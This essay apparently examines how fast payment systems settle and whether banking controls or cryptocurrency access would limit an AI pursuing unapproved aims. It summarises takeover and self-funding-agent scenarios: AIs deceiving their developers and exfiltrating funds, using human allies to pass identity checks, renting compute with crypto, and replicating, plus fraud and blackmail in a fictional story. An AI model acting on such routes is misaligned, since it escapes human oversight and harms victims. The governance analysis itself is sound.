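# How fast an AI could move and spend money: payment settlement, banking controls and cryptocurrency

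## How money moves, and where the delays come from

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as browsing, buying or sending payments. It can read, plan and write far faster than a person, but its money may not move any faster. The speed of payment matters for AI safety because an AI that pursued aims its developers and users had not approved would probably need to pay for computers, services and people's work. If its money took days to arrive, somebody might notice what it was doing in the meantime.

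An AI that thinks quickly can spend less time deciding on a payment, but this has very little effect on how long banks take to carry it out. Most money exists as entries in bank records, which only the banks can change. They do so on their own timetables, which range from a few seconds to several days.

### One transfer, step by step

The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), an international committee of central banks, defines a payment in *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems* as the payer's transfer of a monetary claim on a party acceptable to the payee. The claim is usually a bank deposit. A company with $40,000 in the bank holds its bank's promise to pay $40,000. When the company pays a seller who uses a different bank, the seller ends up with a promise from that bank instead. The seller's bank will want something in exchange for taking on this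 debt.

Suppose the company is buying servers. It gives its bank an instruction with the amount and the seller's account. The bank checks that the instruction is genuine and that the company's account holds enough money, and it may screen the payment for fraud. It then sends a message over a payment rail, a system that carries payments between institutions. The money moves only at settlement, when the company's bank transfers funds to the seller's bank and so discharges what it owes. The seller can't spend the money until its bank credits its account. The Federal Reserve Board, which oversees the US central bank, likewise distinguishes "clearing", the exchange of information about a payment, from "settlement", the debiting and crediting of accounts.

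FedNow, the service for instant payments that the US central bank opened in July 2023, runs through this sequence about as quickly as any bank system does. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) divide a customer's payment into four stages:

1. **Validation.** FedNow checks the message's digital signature and format, whether both banks take part, and whether the amount is within the limit. Banks can also switch on checks against lists of blocked accounts and thresholds for account activity.
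2. **Response.** The receiving bank accepts the payment, rejects it, or accepts it "without posting", which means that it takes the money but does not yet credit its customer. If it gives no answer in time, FedNow rejects the payment.
3. **Settlement.** FedNow records a debit to the sending bank's account at the Federal Reserve and a credit to the receiving bank's account.
4. **Notification.** FedNow tells both banks that the payment has settled. The receiving bank must then make the money available to its customer immediately, unless it accepted without posting.

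FedNow allows 20 seconds for a payment to settle or fail. Before FedNow launched, the Federal Reserve's *Asked and answered* (2021) predicted that most payments would take only a few seconds.

The 20 seconds run from the time stamp on the sending bank's message, so they do not cover anything the bank did before sending it. If a bank holds a customer's instruction for six hours while an employee looks into it and then releases the payment, FedNow still settles it in seconds. At the other end, the receiving bank can accept a payment without posting it, an option the Federal Reserve Banks provide for cases where screening software suggests that the recipient may have no right to the money. The bank then has until midnight, Eastern Time, at the end of the next business day to credit the customer or send the money back, and longer if it still suspects that the law permits neither. For a payment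 that arrives at 6 p.m. on an ordinary Friday, that first deadline is 78 hours away. Even on the fastest rail, then, either bank can hold a payment for a slow human review, which an AI customer could not shorten by thinking harder.

### Settlement and finality

Saying a payment has "gone through" can cover several events that may happen at different times. The payment message may arrive before the banks settle, and the recipient may see the money in an account while the sender's bank can still take it back. Finality is the point after which nobody can undo the payment without the recipient's consent or a legal order. The CPMI calls final settlement "a legally defined moment", so the payment system's rules and the law behind them determine when it occurs, whatever a customer's screen shows. It contrasts this with a provisional transfer, which at least one party still has the right to revoke.

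Systems also differ in whether the banks settle before or after the recipient gets the money. When the receiving bank accepts a FedNow payment without posting it, settlement between the banks is final before the customer can use the money. In some other instant systems, the recipient gets final funds at once and the banks settle with each other later. CPMI's *Fast payments* (2016) treats this second arrangement as a loan, because the recipient's bank has paid out money that it has not yet received. Partly for this reason, banks in slower systems tend to wait for settlement before they credit the recipient. Some give a quick provisional credit, which they can withdraw if settlement fails.

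For anyone trying to spend money quickly, finality matters more than the first notification, because a cautious seller will hold back the goods until the buyer can no longer reverse the payment. Early finality also helps a payer who had no right to the money, since the victim's bank then has to ask for it back and the other side may refuse.

### Batch, gross and instant systems

Batch systems collect many payments and process them together at set times. The main American one is the Automated Clearing House (ACH) network, which carries most wages and a large share of bills. *How ACH Payments Work*, published by Nacha, the association that writes the network's rules, describes how wages move through it. The employer sends its bank a list of workers and amounts. The bank combines this list with files from other employers and passes them to one of two operators, the Federal Reserve or a private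 company called The Clearing House. The operator sorts the payments by destination, and each worker's bank then credits the worker's account. According to Nacha's *ACH Payments Fact Sheet*, the network settles four times every banking day and never on weekends or federal holidays. A payment that just misses one settlement waits for the next, whether a person or a machine sent it. Nacha estimates that about 80% of ACH payments settle within one banking day, and its same-day option can take as little as a few hours. Under a Nacha rule in force since September 18, 2026, banks must make ordinary credits available to recipients by 9 a.m. local time on the settlement date.

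Weekends lengthen these delays. In an example from the CPMI, a payer sends an ordinary payment on a Sunday, the banks start to act on it on Monday, and the recipient can use the money on Tuesday. Banks still process payments in batches partly because it is economical. If one bank's customers owe another bank's customers $10 million and are owed $9 million in return, the two banks can net the debts and settle with a single transfer of $1 million.

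Real-time gross settlement gives up that saving. Each payment settles individually and for its full value ("gross"), as soon as the system processes it ("real-time"). Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's wire service, works this way. Settlement is immediate, final and irrevocable, and a single transfer can carry up to one cent less than $10 billion, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Action To Expand Fedwire Funds Service and National Settlement Service* (2025). The average payment in 2024 was $5.4 million, but the median was about $18,000. Fedwire's main delays come from weekends and holidays. It closes at 7 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday and reopens at 9 p.m. on Sunday, so nothing settles for 50 hours, and a Monday holiday adds another 24. The Board expects to add Sundays and weekday holidays in 2028 or 2029.

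Instant payment systems deliver money to the recipient within seconds at any hour, so payments don't have to wait for a batch or the next business day. The Federal Reserve Board's definition also requires the banks to settle with each other at nearly the same moment, as they do in FedNow. Not every country's system meets that definition, but CPMI's *Developments in retail fast payments and implications for RTGS systems* (2021) found that more of them were settling each payment individually in real time. Instant payment systems usually cap the size of each payment. FedNow's cap is $10 million, and many banks set their own caps lower.

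Computing accounts for little of the delay in any of these designs. The long waits come from timetables, banks' reluctance to pay out money they have not received, and human review of payments that look wrong.

### From nothing to a purchase

Transferring money is one step in a longer process. Someone who starts with nothing and wants to buy a warehouse full of computers, for example, has to acquire money, hold it in an account, move it, convert it if the seller wants another currency, and then make the purchase. Each step involves its own institutions and delays. If an AI agent sold American shares at a profit, it would receive the proceeds one business day after the trade, an interval known as T+1. It would need an account in somebody's name, so it would face the identity checks that banks must make on new customers. If the computer seller were abroad, the payment might pass through a correspondent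 bank, which holds accounts for foreign banks and passes on their payments. Cryptocurrency would replace some of these steps with others, including a wait until a transaction on a blockchain becomes hard to reverse.

Many of these steps cannot overlap. Nobody can spend the proceeds of a sale before they arrive, or send money from an account that does not exist yet. The total time is therefore the sum of the times taken by the steps that must follow one another, and speeding up one step saves at most the time it used to take.

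Suppose a project needs 10 hours of planning and 90 hours of institutional steps. An AI that plans 100 times faster than a person cuts the planning to 0.1 hours, so the total falls from 100 hours to 90.1. In general, with P hours of planning, I hours of institutional steps and planning that is k times faster, the total is P/k + I, which can't fall below I however large k is. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

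| Planning speed | Planning (hours) | Institutional steps (hours) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 10 times faster | 1 | 90 | 91 |
| 100 times faster | 0.1 | 90 | 90.1 |
| Human, faster institutions | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 100 times faster, faster institutions | 0.1 | 9 | 9.1 |

If banks and sellers cut their part to 9 hours, as in the last two rows, fast planning reduces the total from 19 hours to 9.1. The faster the institutions become, the larger the share of the total time an AI saves by planning quickly. The spread of instant payments helps make institutions faster, and banks' use of AI in their own reviews would too.

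The calculation also assumes that an AI can't shorten any of the 90 hours, which may be wrong. When a bank asks a customer for an invoice, part of the delay is the bank's queue and part is the customer's search for the invoice, which an AI could eliminate. An AI could also prepare in advance. If the invented 90 hours were made up of 50 for opening an account, 25 for a transfer and 15 for the seller's paperwork, an AI that already had the use of an account would skip the first 50, and its total would drop to 40.1 hours. It could save more time by dealing with the paperwork during the transfer. My guess would be wrong if it rested on thinking speed alone, because patience and preparation can save more hours here than fast thinking does.

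### Delay and throughput

Delay is how long one payment takes, and throughput is how much money can move in a day. A payment system can do badly on one and very well on the other. A single ACH payment is slow, but Nacha counted $93 trillion in ACH payments in 2025, or roughly $370 billion per banking day. FedNow settles payments in seconds, but it carried about $2.3 billion a day that year, roughly 1/160 as much, according to the Federal Reserve's *FedNow Service Volume and Value Statistics* (2026). Fedwire carries far more than either, at over $4.7 trillion on an average day, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services, the Reserve Banks' payments arm. These figures measure how much customers chose to send, which is little guide to the most each system could carry. FedNow's 2025 total, for example, was about 22 times its 2024 total.

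A single payer will reach the limits on its own account long before it strains a national payment system. An account that can send $50,000 a day by instant payment needs 20 days to move $1 million, even though each payment arrives in seconds. A single wire for the full amount would arrive the same day, even if it spent three hours in review.

Sending more payments does not increase the delay as long as they can travel together. An AI that sends 1,000 batch payments before the same cutoff waits about as long as if it had sent one. Delays add up when the same money has to make many trips. Suppose $100,000 earns 1% each time its owner pays it out and gets it back. If a round trip takes five days, the money can make 20 trips in 100 days and grow to about $122,000. If a round trip takes one day, it can make 100 trips and grow to about $270,000. Trading inside a single brokerage account mostly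 avoids these delays because the money never leaves the broker.

Banks also have a throughput limit because each can pay out only what it has on hand or can borrow. The private American instant-payment service settles against a joint account at the Federal Reserve that its member banks fill beforehand. In comments to the Federal Reserve Board, large banks said it is hard to judge how much to put in before a weekend or holiday. Banks can top up through FedNow's transfers between institutions, but they have fewer ways to raise cash for an unexpected rush of payments while Fedwire is closed.

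## Three views on whether financial controls would slow an AI

Writers on AI risk disagree about how much financial controls would hinder an AI trying to gather and spend money. Some think that banks and payment companies could cut it off. Others think it would pay in cryptocurrency, or through people willing to help it, and so avoid most of the banks' controls. A third view is that payments matter little either way, because earning money and buying things with it take much longer than sending it.

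### Cutting off the money

Peter Denton, who works in the Bank of England's Payments Operations Division, argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) that control over payments may be one of the best levers people have over AI agents. The post appeared on the Bank's staff blog and gives his own views, not the Bank's.

Denton starts from a policy aimed at chips. Governments that want some say over the development of powerful AI have looked to computing power because officials can find large clusters of chips, keep buyers from getting them, count them, and deal with only a few suppliers. Controlling chips helps less once a model exists, because developers can make a finished model far more useful with better prompts, longer inputs or new tools. The AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls this "unhobbling". Denton treats the ability to pay as one of these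 tools. An AI that can spend money can hire people for tasks it does badly, rent computers to run copies of itself, or buy advertising to change what people think of AI.

Denton argues that money has the same four properties as chips. Every payment has an amount, so a rule can cap it. Banks and card networks can see payments and refuse them, and a small number of institutions handle a large share of them. On this last point he draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who study how global networks give some governments power over others. Such networks tend to form around a few hubs. Whoever has authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon" effect, and can also block it, which they call the "chokepoint" effect. Denton also uses "chokepoint" for the hub itself, meaning an institution that can watch or block the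 many payments that pass through it.

Existing law already works this way. Financial firms must check their customers' identities, and anti-money-laundering rules require them to monitor payments and report suspicious ones. Plenty of illicit money still gets through, but Denton argues that enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it makes the unwanted behaviour difficult enough.

An AI may run on many cloud services in several countries, so there may be no single machine to unplug. But if it relies on companies such as Visa, Stripe and SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks worldwide, those companies could act as a "kill switch" by withdrawing its access. The software would keep running, but in Denton's view it would lose the ability to act "at a meaningful scale" in today's economy.

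Denton would build a separate tier for AI agents and leave people's control over their own money as it is. He suggests five measures:

- compulsory registration of the wallets that agents control
- tighter management of the software interfaces through which agents reach payment services
- limits on what these wallets may pay for, and on the number or value of payments
- systems that flag unusual payments and pass them up for review
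- powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

This appeals to him partly because such access is easy to revoke, and because regulators could relax the rules if fears about AI agents proved overblown.

These measures suit agents whose owners have declared them to the bank. A bank can enforce a cap of $500 a day on a wallet it knows an AI agent controls, but if the agent uses its owner's ordinary account, the bank may not know that a machine is making the decisions. Denton describes how a *Washington Post* journalist's OpenAI agent, Operator, spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. The journalist had reason to object, but a card company would probably not have found a grocery order suspicious. Denton accepts that the line between human and AI activity will blur as people delegate more decisions.

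He also expects the objection that an AI could hold a cryptocurrency wallet without a bank's permission. He replies that most hiring and purchasing still runs through the regulated financial system, so an AI would usually have to convert its crypto into ordinary money. The services that convert between the two, known as on-ramps and off-ramps, can act as chokepoints. He also expects new hubs to form inside crypto, such as exchanges and the issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold the value of a currency, usually the dollar. He is less sure here than elsewhere, and allows that crypto may stay decentralised enough to need different tools.

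### Going around the banks

The computer scientists Bill Marino and Ari Juels think that cryptocurrency weakens controls much more than this. Their paper *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (2025, revised 2026) traces the danger to how blockchains work. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep copies of and add to by agreement. Anyone with the secret key to an address can spend the funds recorded there. Marino and Juels argue that four properties follow from this design, each of which removes something that banks provide.

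The first property, sovereignty, means that no institution sits between payer and recipient, so a government generally has nobody it can order to halt the payment or freeze the account. Immutability means that the computers keeping the record do not erase a transaction once they have accepted it. Pseudonymity means that the record shows addresses instead of names, which makes it hard to work out who is paying, or even whether the payer is a person. The last property, trustless exchange, depends on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out when set conditions are met. For example, a company that would be foolish to sell computing time on credit to an anonymous stranger might still accept the stranger's business if a smart contract already held the money and would release it on delivery.

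Marino and Juels's main example is an AI agent told to increase its crypto holdings however it likes. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Investigators may struggle to identify who or what created it, and switching off the agent would not end the scheme, because the contract would stay on the blockchain and could keep taking money from new victims. They conclude that the ability to use cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, and they cite several mishaps with agents that held crypto wallets as early signs of trouble.

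Marino and Juels say that ordinary payments can often be reversed, which is true of many card and batch payments but not of settled Fedwire or FedNow transfers. Some of the contrast between banks and cryptocurrency is therefore weaker than it looks. The stronger difference is that wired money ends up at a bank that knows its customer and has to obey a court, while a crypto payment may end up at an address that no institution controls.

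Marino and Juels concede that identity checks at on-ramps and off-ramps can reveal who owns an address, and that stablecoin issuers can freeze their own tokens. They also concede that the public record of transactions helps investigators as well as criminals, and that the people running Ethereum, a large blockchain, have rolled it back at least once. But they argue that some exchanges and issuers enforce their rules poorly, and that wider use of stablecoins may leave users with less need to convert their money. They accept that any gap in the four properties would make the harms milder.

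Their remedies are also close to Denton's: spending limits, wallets that need a human signature as well as the agent's, monitoring for unusual activity, and human approval of payments that look odd. Developers can build these safeguards into a wallet they give an agent, but the safeguards wouldn't apply if the agent learned to set up its own wallet. Marino and Juels therefore want developers to test every agent for this ability before release, including agents never meant to handle money.

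An AI that can receive and send money without a bank still has to get some. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe how it might pay its own way. By a self-sovereign agent they mean an AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, with no person taking part in its operation. They set out a path to it in four levels. At the lowest, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computers, and can end everything by shutting down a process. At the next level, the agent covers its own costs:

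E[R] ≥ C(model use) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(transaction fees) + C(failed attempts)

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and the right-hand side is its spending over the same period. Money alone doesn't make such an agent safe from its opponents. If it runs on one cloud account and the provider closes that account, the agent stops, however much money it has.

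At the next level, the agent uses its surplus to rent more servers and start copies of itself. The copies persist as a group if the agent starts new ones faster than people shut old ones down. At the highest level, the agents also change their methods as platforms block the old ones. Qu and colleagues argue that most of the necessary parts already exist, including services that sell computing for cryptocurrency.

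That detail matters for Denton's reply, in which he expects an AI to need an off-ramp because most of what it wants is priced in ordinary money. Computing, which an AI would need to keep running and make copies of itself, is an exception at least some of the time. But Qu and colleagues' argument relies on crypto partly because an AI has no legal identity of its own and so would have trouble with ordinary banks. That is close to admitting that identity checks work, at least against an AI with no person's name to use.

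The earnings they cite are modest. One agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. Another system costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and that running cost would keep $32 a week, so it would need more than five weeks to save enough to run one copy for a week. The blogging money also came through online platforms, which would normally want to know who they were paying.

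Qu and colleagues treat earning as the hardest part, and cite a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. That score dates from October 2025, so it is a poor guide to what newer agents can do. The index also leaves out finding clients and collecting payment, and an agent could complete a project without making a profit. But if newer agents can complete a large share of such projects, much of the reason to think an AI could not earn a living no longer holds.

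Qu and colleagues argue that central control by cloud companies and governments affects the "prevalence, not existence" of self-funding agents. Denton could agree, because his claim is about scale, and theirs is that some of these agents will get past the controls. Both claims would hold if a few hundred poor agents were renting servers with cryptocurrency. Denton and Qu's group would disagree about whether a few such agents could grow into something large, and Qu and colleagues warn that botnets (networks of hijacked computers) also looked marginal at first.

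### Money in takeover scenarios

Stories about AI takeover usually depend on the AI becoming rich, but give little detail about how it would collect or pay out the money. In an influential example, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines several hundred million copies of an AI with roughly human abilities. He argues that they could earn money by trading in financial markets or developing new technology, then use it to buy or rent more hardware and run more copies, until they had a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

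Karnofsky mentions payments mostly in passing. He suggests that AIs that had fooled the company running them might send money to outside bank accounts and use it to acquire property and servers. They could rent the servers through human allies or by posing as ordinary customers, since cloud companies rarely need to meet their customers in person. In a footnote, he adds that an AI could sign a contract and pay by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency. He does not discuss how the AI would open the accounts, what limits they would have, or how long the money would take to arrive.

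The AI's human allies in Karnofsky's scenario are a more serious problem for Denton than Karnofsky's footnote about cryptocurrency. A real person who opens an account and rents a building full of servers will legitimately pass the identity check. Karnofsky suggests that the operation might look like people renting servers to run trading strategies, which is a legal and fairly common business. A bank could still notice that the sums made no sense for that customer, but it would have to do so through its monitoring, because the identity check would have revealed nothing useful.

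The fictional AI in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has more ways of getting resources. The AI, called Sable, copies itself out of the company that built it and needs computers to run on. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, it gains access to 2,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, through some mixture of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and capacity diverted from existing server farms. Over the following months, after the company releases a smaller version to the public, copies of Sable run scams and take honest freelance work, using AI-generated video to get through job interviews.

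Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate objections to any of these methods by saying that the details are illustrations and only the ending is a prediction. On the book's website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say that the story follows one route among many. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they add that they chose an especially slow version among the plausible ones, partly to keep it believable. They compare this to a human playing against a strong chess program, where a spectator can't predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win.

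This is a fair reply to someone who has found a flaw in one method, but it is less convincing when several methods share the same obstacle. The AI would have to receive money from bank fraud or blackmail somewhere and spend it before anybody froze it, and freelance wages would have to go into an account too. If banks were very good at catching all such accounts, having three methods instead of one would help Sable little. Diverted computing capacity is different, because the AI gets the computers without buying anything. Stolen cryptocurrency avoids the banks only if the seller of the computers will take it.

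### Slow earning and slow buying

Critics of takeover scenarios tend to question the steps before and after a payment. They argue that an AI has to find something people will pay for, and that even once it has money, factories and laboratories take time to build and equip. One can infer from these arguments that payments are too quick to matter, but none of the critics discussed here says so outright.

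The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make the most developed of these arguments in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world a great deal but did so through people and organisations that took time to adapt. In a passage that Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they distinguish capability from power, two ideas that talk of "superintelligence" tends to merge. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they restate their thesis as the claim that a long causal chain lies between what AI can do and its effects on society. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank event describe "speed limits" at every stage of that chain. The slides note that electrification required factories to change how they worked, while other technologies have had to wait for new laws, institutions or norms.

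The distinction between capability and power is useful when applied to money. An AI that can pick winning shares has a capability, but it lacks the power to profit from it until it has capital, a brokerage account and someone to take the other side of the trade, none of which a faster payment rail provides.

The argument about adoption carries over less well, because Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with how AI spreads through a whole economy. An AI trying to rent servers needs only one seller with servers to spare, even if hospitals and law firms haven't yet reorganised themselves. Critics have also questioned the general argument. The essay *AI is not normal technology* grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it doesn't follow that AI is like earlier technologies.

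Another argument is that money does not easily buy results. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of two rocket companies. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he started Blue Origin, and for most of its history the company had much more funding than SpaceX, which began two years later. SpaceX still pulled far ahead, with about 13,000 employees to Blue Origin's 11,000. Bezos could easily pay his staff, but he couldn't buy a culture and people as good as SpaceX's.

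An AI might not have Bezos's problem, at least for work done on a computer. If it needed a thousand good engineers, it could rent servers and run a thousand copies of itself, as Karnofsky imagines. The essay's title suggests that its author also expects money to become more useful once AI can do what people do. An AI would still have Bezos's problem with work that needs physical labor, buildings or a trusted human name, and with computers that haven't been built yet.

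How much payment delays matter therefore depends on how fast the rest of the process is. Suppose, in the replication race from *Self-Sovereign Agent*, that each copy of an AI needs 30 days to earn the price of another copy, and that a crypto payment adds almost no time. The group grows if copies survive for more than 30 days on average. If the AI has to use a bank transfer that takes three days, they have to survive for more than 33. The delay changes the outcome only if copies last between 30 and 33 days on average, so here it hardly matters who is right about payments.

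If each copy can instead earn the price of another in an hour, the group grows with instant payment as long as copies last longer than an hour. With the three-day transfer, they have to last more than 73 hours, which gives people over three days to find each copy and shut it down. The delay, which was minor when earning was slow, is now nearly all of the AI's waiting time. These numbers are invented, and an AI with savings could pay for new copies before its latest earnings arrived. People who think earning will always be slow can reasonably ignore payment delays, but the delays should matter a lot to anyone who expects AI to earn very quickly, including many of the writers who worry most about takeover.

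### Four points of disagreement

Much of this argument turns on facts about finance that people can check.

Some payments settle in seconds and others wait over a weekend, so either side can find an example that suits it. The relevant speed is that of the route an AI would need, which may include selling shares, paying someone abroad or converting cryptocurrency. Denton's argument does not require payments to be slow, because a card company that has already closed an account can refuse its next payment however fast the network is. Slow payments help when nobody has spotted the problem yet, because they give people more time to notice it.

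How much financial controls would slow an AI also depends on whether it can get and keep accounts. Denton's kill switch works only if the AI stays locked out. If an AI that loses one account can open another that afternoon, withdrawing access will only interrupt it. Qu and colleagues think that ordinary banking would be hard for an AI acting in no person's name, but Karnofsky and the Sable story both describe an AI that has people to act through. The relevant evidence is how well banks detect false identities, how often they notice that someone else is using a genuine customer's account, and how long such accounts tend to stay open.

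People may also fail to stop or reverse a payment in time. Denton's measures include flags and human review, but a flag reviewed days later does little about a payment that is already final. Limits can make up for slow review. An account that holds $1 million and can send at most $50,000 a day would lose about $150,000 if the bank needed three days to notice a problem. Without the limit, the full $1 million could leave in the first minute. Once money has left, recovering it depends on whether it is still at an institution that can freeze it. Marino and Juels expect cryptocurrency to make the biggest difference at this stage.

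Finally, a purchase may take longer than its payment, depending heavily on what the AI wants to buy. It can rent a server through a web page, and the seller may ask for little more than a working card, so the bank might be the slowest institution involved. To fill a warehouse with new chips, the AI would have to join a manufacturer's waiting list, secure a supply of electricity and get somebody to sign a contract. Even a bank transfer that took a week might finish well before the warehouse was ready.

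## How fast domestic payments move

An American can pay someone else in the country by batch payment on the ACH network, wire, card or instant payment. These methods differ in speed, operating hours, maximum payment size and how long a payment can still be reversed.

| Way to pay | When the recipient gets the money | Hours | Largest single payment | Can the payer's side undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
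| Standard ACH | Usually the next banking day | Banking days | Just under $100 million | Sometimes, for days or weeks |
| Same Day ACH | Within hours | Banking days | $1 million | As for standard ACH |
| Fedwire | Almost at once after the bank sends it | 22 hours each business day | One cent under $10 billion | No |
| Card | Seller gets approval in seconds and money in a day or more | Any hour for approvals | The card's limit or the account balance | Yes, for months, through a dispute |
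| RTP and FedNow | Within seconds | Any hour | $10 million | No |

An AI with a lot of money would hardly need instant payments during a weekday. A customer with $1 billion in the bank can move the whole sum in one Fedwire payment if the bank is willing to send it, and large companies could pay this way long before FedNow existed. Instant systems mainly let customers pay at night, on weekends and in amounts too small to justify a wire fee.

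Batch payments are getting faster, but most still wait overnight. Nacha (2026) counted $3.9 trillion in Same Day ACH payments in 2025, about 4% of the value on the network. Same Day ACH carried $1.3 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $980 billion a year earlier, according to Digital Transactions' *Another Banner Quarter for ACH Transactions* (2026). In the third quarter, the number of payments rose 36.7% to 470.4 million, according to PYMNTS' *Same Day ACH Volume Jumps 37%* (2026). About a third of ACH money moves by debit, meaning the recipient pulls it from the payer's account. A debit can bounce after the recipient has seen it arrive, and consumers have about 60 days to dispute one they did not authorise.

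When a buyer pays by card, the card company approves the purchase within seconds, but the seller usually waits a day or more for the money. Most sellers treat the approval as good enough, so a cloud company that accepts a card can switch on a server long before any bank has settled the payment. Settlement times are therefore a poor guide to how quickly an AI could get what it wanted through small purchases. The card's limit would restrict it more than the settlement time.

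Other American services also give people money before the banks have settled. Wang and Phan (2026), in *FedNow and the Development of U.S. Fast Payments*, call these "instant-feel" payments. Zelle, which many banks build into their apps, updates both customers' balances immediately, although the banks may settle later through ACH. Visa and Mastercard can send money to a debit card within seconds but settle on their usual schedule. Payment apps that pay out before settlement rely on verifying their users and scoring transactions for fraud. An AI using a new account might therefore wait longer for its money than a long-standing customer would.

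### Instant payments and their rising limits

The United States has two systems that settle instant payments between banks. The Clearing House, which large banks own, opened RTP (Real-Time Payments) in 2017 with a cap of $25,000 per payment. It has raised the cap several times, most recently to $10 million in February 2025, according to U.S. Bank's *Instant payments*. The Federal Reserve's system, FedNow, raised its cap from $500,000 to $1 million in 2025, and then to $10 million on November 12 of that year (*Customer credit transfer and liquidity management transfer network limit increases*, 2025). The Reserve Banks' payments arm said in *FedNow® Service will raise transaction limit to $10 million* (2025) that companies wanted to pay suppliers and close property sales with instant payments, including after hours.

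The table's figures come from The Clearing House's *RTP® Network Volume and Value Statistics* and *Always Ready. The RTP® Network, Trusted by Financial Institutions Nationwide*, the Federal Reserve's annual totals, and the quarterly totals in Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow* (2026).

| | RTP | FedNow |
|---|---|---|
| Payments in 2025 | 447 million | 8.41 million |
| Value in 2025 | $1.45 trillion | $853 billion |
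| Average payment in 2025 | $3,252 | $101,435 |
| Latest quarter | July to September 2026 | April to June 2026 |
| Payments in that quarter | 150 million | 5.0 million |
| Value in that quarter | $621 billion | $275 billion |
| Average payment in that quarter | about $4,100 | about $55,000 |

RTP's higher cap had a large effect. RTP carried almost six times as much value in 2025 as in 2024, while the number of payments grew by less than a third. Six weeks after the change, payments of more than $1 million made up 52% of the value that Bank of America sent through RTP, PYMNTS reported. Companies evidently wanted to make large instant payments that the old cap didn't allow.

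Raising FedNow's payment limit to $10 million had no such effect. FedNow carried $307 billion in the quarter before the change and less in each of the next three. The number of payments rose 83% between the first and second quarters of 2026, but their total value rose only 1%, so most of the growth came from small payments.

These systems run all night, and U.S. Bank says 45% of RTP payments are made overnight, at weekends or on holidays, so a payment at 3 a.m. is not suspicious in itself. But customers can send one only if their bank offers the service. RTP reaches nearly 75% of American bank accounts, and FedNow reached about half of checking and savings accounts by mid-2026, according to Banking Dive. An account that can receive payments can't always send them. FedNow's chief executive, Nick Stanescu, told PYMNTS in *FedNow Head Watches Banks Race to Catch Nonbanks as Growth Surges* that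 banks can start by only receiving payments, and that a few at first limit sending to certain hours.

### Moving $1 billion

At the $10 million cap, $1 billion takes 100 instant payments. Even if each one used FedNow's full 20 seconds, sending them one after another would take no more than 34 minutes, and a bank could send many at the same time. The same sum would have taken 2,000 payments at FedNow's old cap of $500,000 and 40,000 at RTP's original cap.

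The sending bank would need $1 billion available to settle them. That is about a third of what FedNow carried on an average day in the second quarter of 2026, and about a seventh of RTP's daily average in September. A very large bank might have that much at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, but a small one would probably run out of money first. The markets where banks raise cash keep limited hours (PYMNTS, *Real-Time Payments Are Changing the Economics of Corporate Liquidity*, 2026), so it might not be able to raise more in time.

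Most customers would hit their own bank's transfer limit long before the bank ran short of funds, and consumer limits are often low. In 2025, Bank of America let personal customers send $3,500 a day through Zelle. At that rate, one account would need more than 780 years to send $1 billion. The UK's national system accepts up to £1 million per payment, but HSBC let personal customers send only £25,000 a day online.

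A company's treasurer can negotiate far higher limits, because a large business has ordinary reasons to pay a supplier $5 million. How fast an AI could move money within the United States therefore depends less on the payment rail than on whose account it uses. It could make small purchases within seconds from a consumer's account but would need years to spend a fortune that way, whereas it could send the same amount in a morning through a large company's payment system, unless the bank held the payment to ask about it.

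### Instant payments in other countries

The UK has had instant payments since 2008, when its banks launched Faster Payments. Sums above the system's £1 million cap usually go through CHAPS, the Bank of England's wire system, which operates on working days and has no upper limit. In the euro area, EU law has required banks since October 2025 to let customers send instant euro payments, which must arrive within ten seconds. The scheme banks use for these payments dropped its €100,000 cap the same month.

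India's UPI connects bank accounts to phone apps. It normally allows up to ₹100,000 (a little over $1,000) per payment, with higher limits for some purposes, such as taxes and hospital bills. In Brazil, banks set each customer's limit for Pix, which the central bank launched in 2020. Payments between individuals are usually limited to R$1,000 (a little under $200) from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m.

People in Brazil and India use instant payments much as people elsewhere use cash. Wang and Phan cite 2023 figures of 27 instant payments per person per month in Brazil and 11 in India. The US figure in early 2026 was 0.12. Wang and Phan put the average Pix payment at about $92 and the average UPI payment at about $6. An AI hiring many people for small jobs could pay them more easily in Brazil than in the United States, because so many Brazilians already accept instant payments. Moving a large sum through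 consumer accounts would be harder, especially at night.

### The theft through C&M Software

On the night of June 30, 2025, thieves moved a large sum through Pix using access they had bought from an employee of C&M Software, a company that connects smaller Brazilian financial institutions to the central bank's payment systems. They sent the money from reserve accounts, which C&M's clients held at the central bank to settle their payments.

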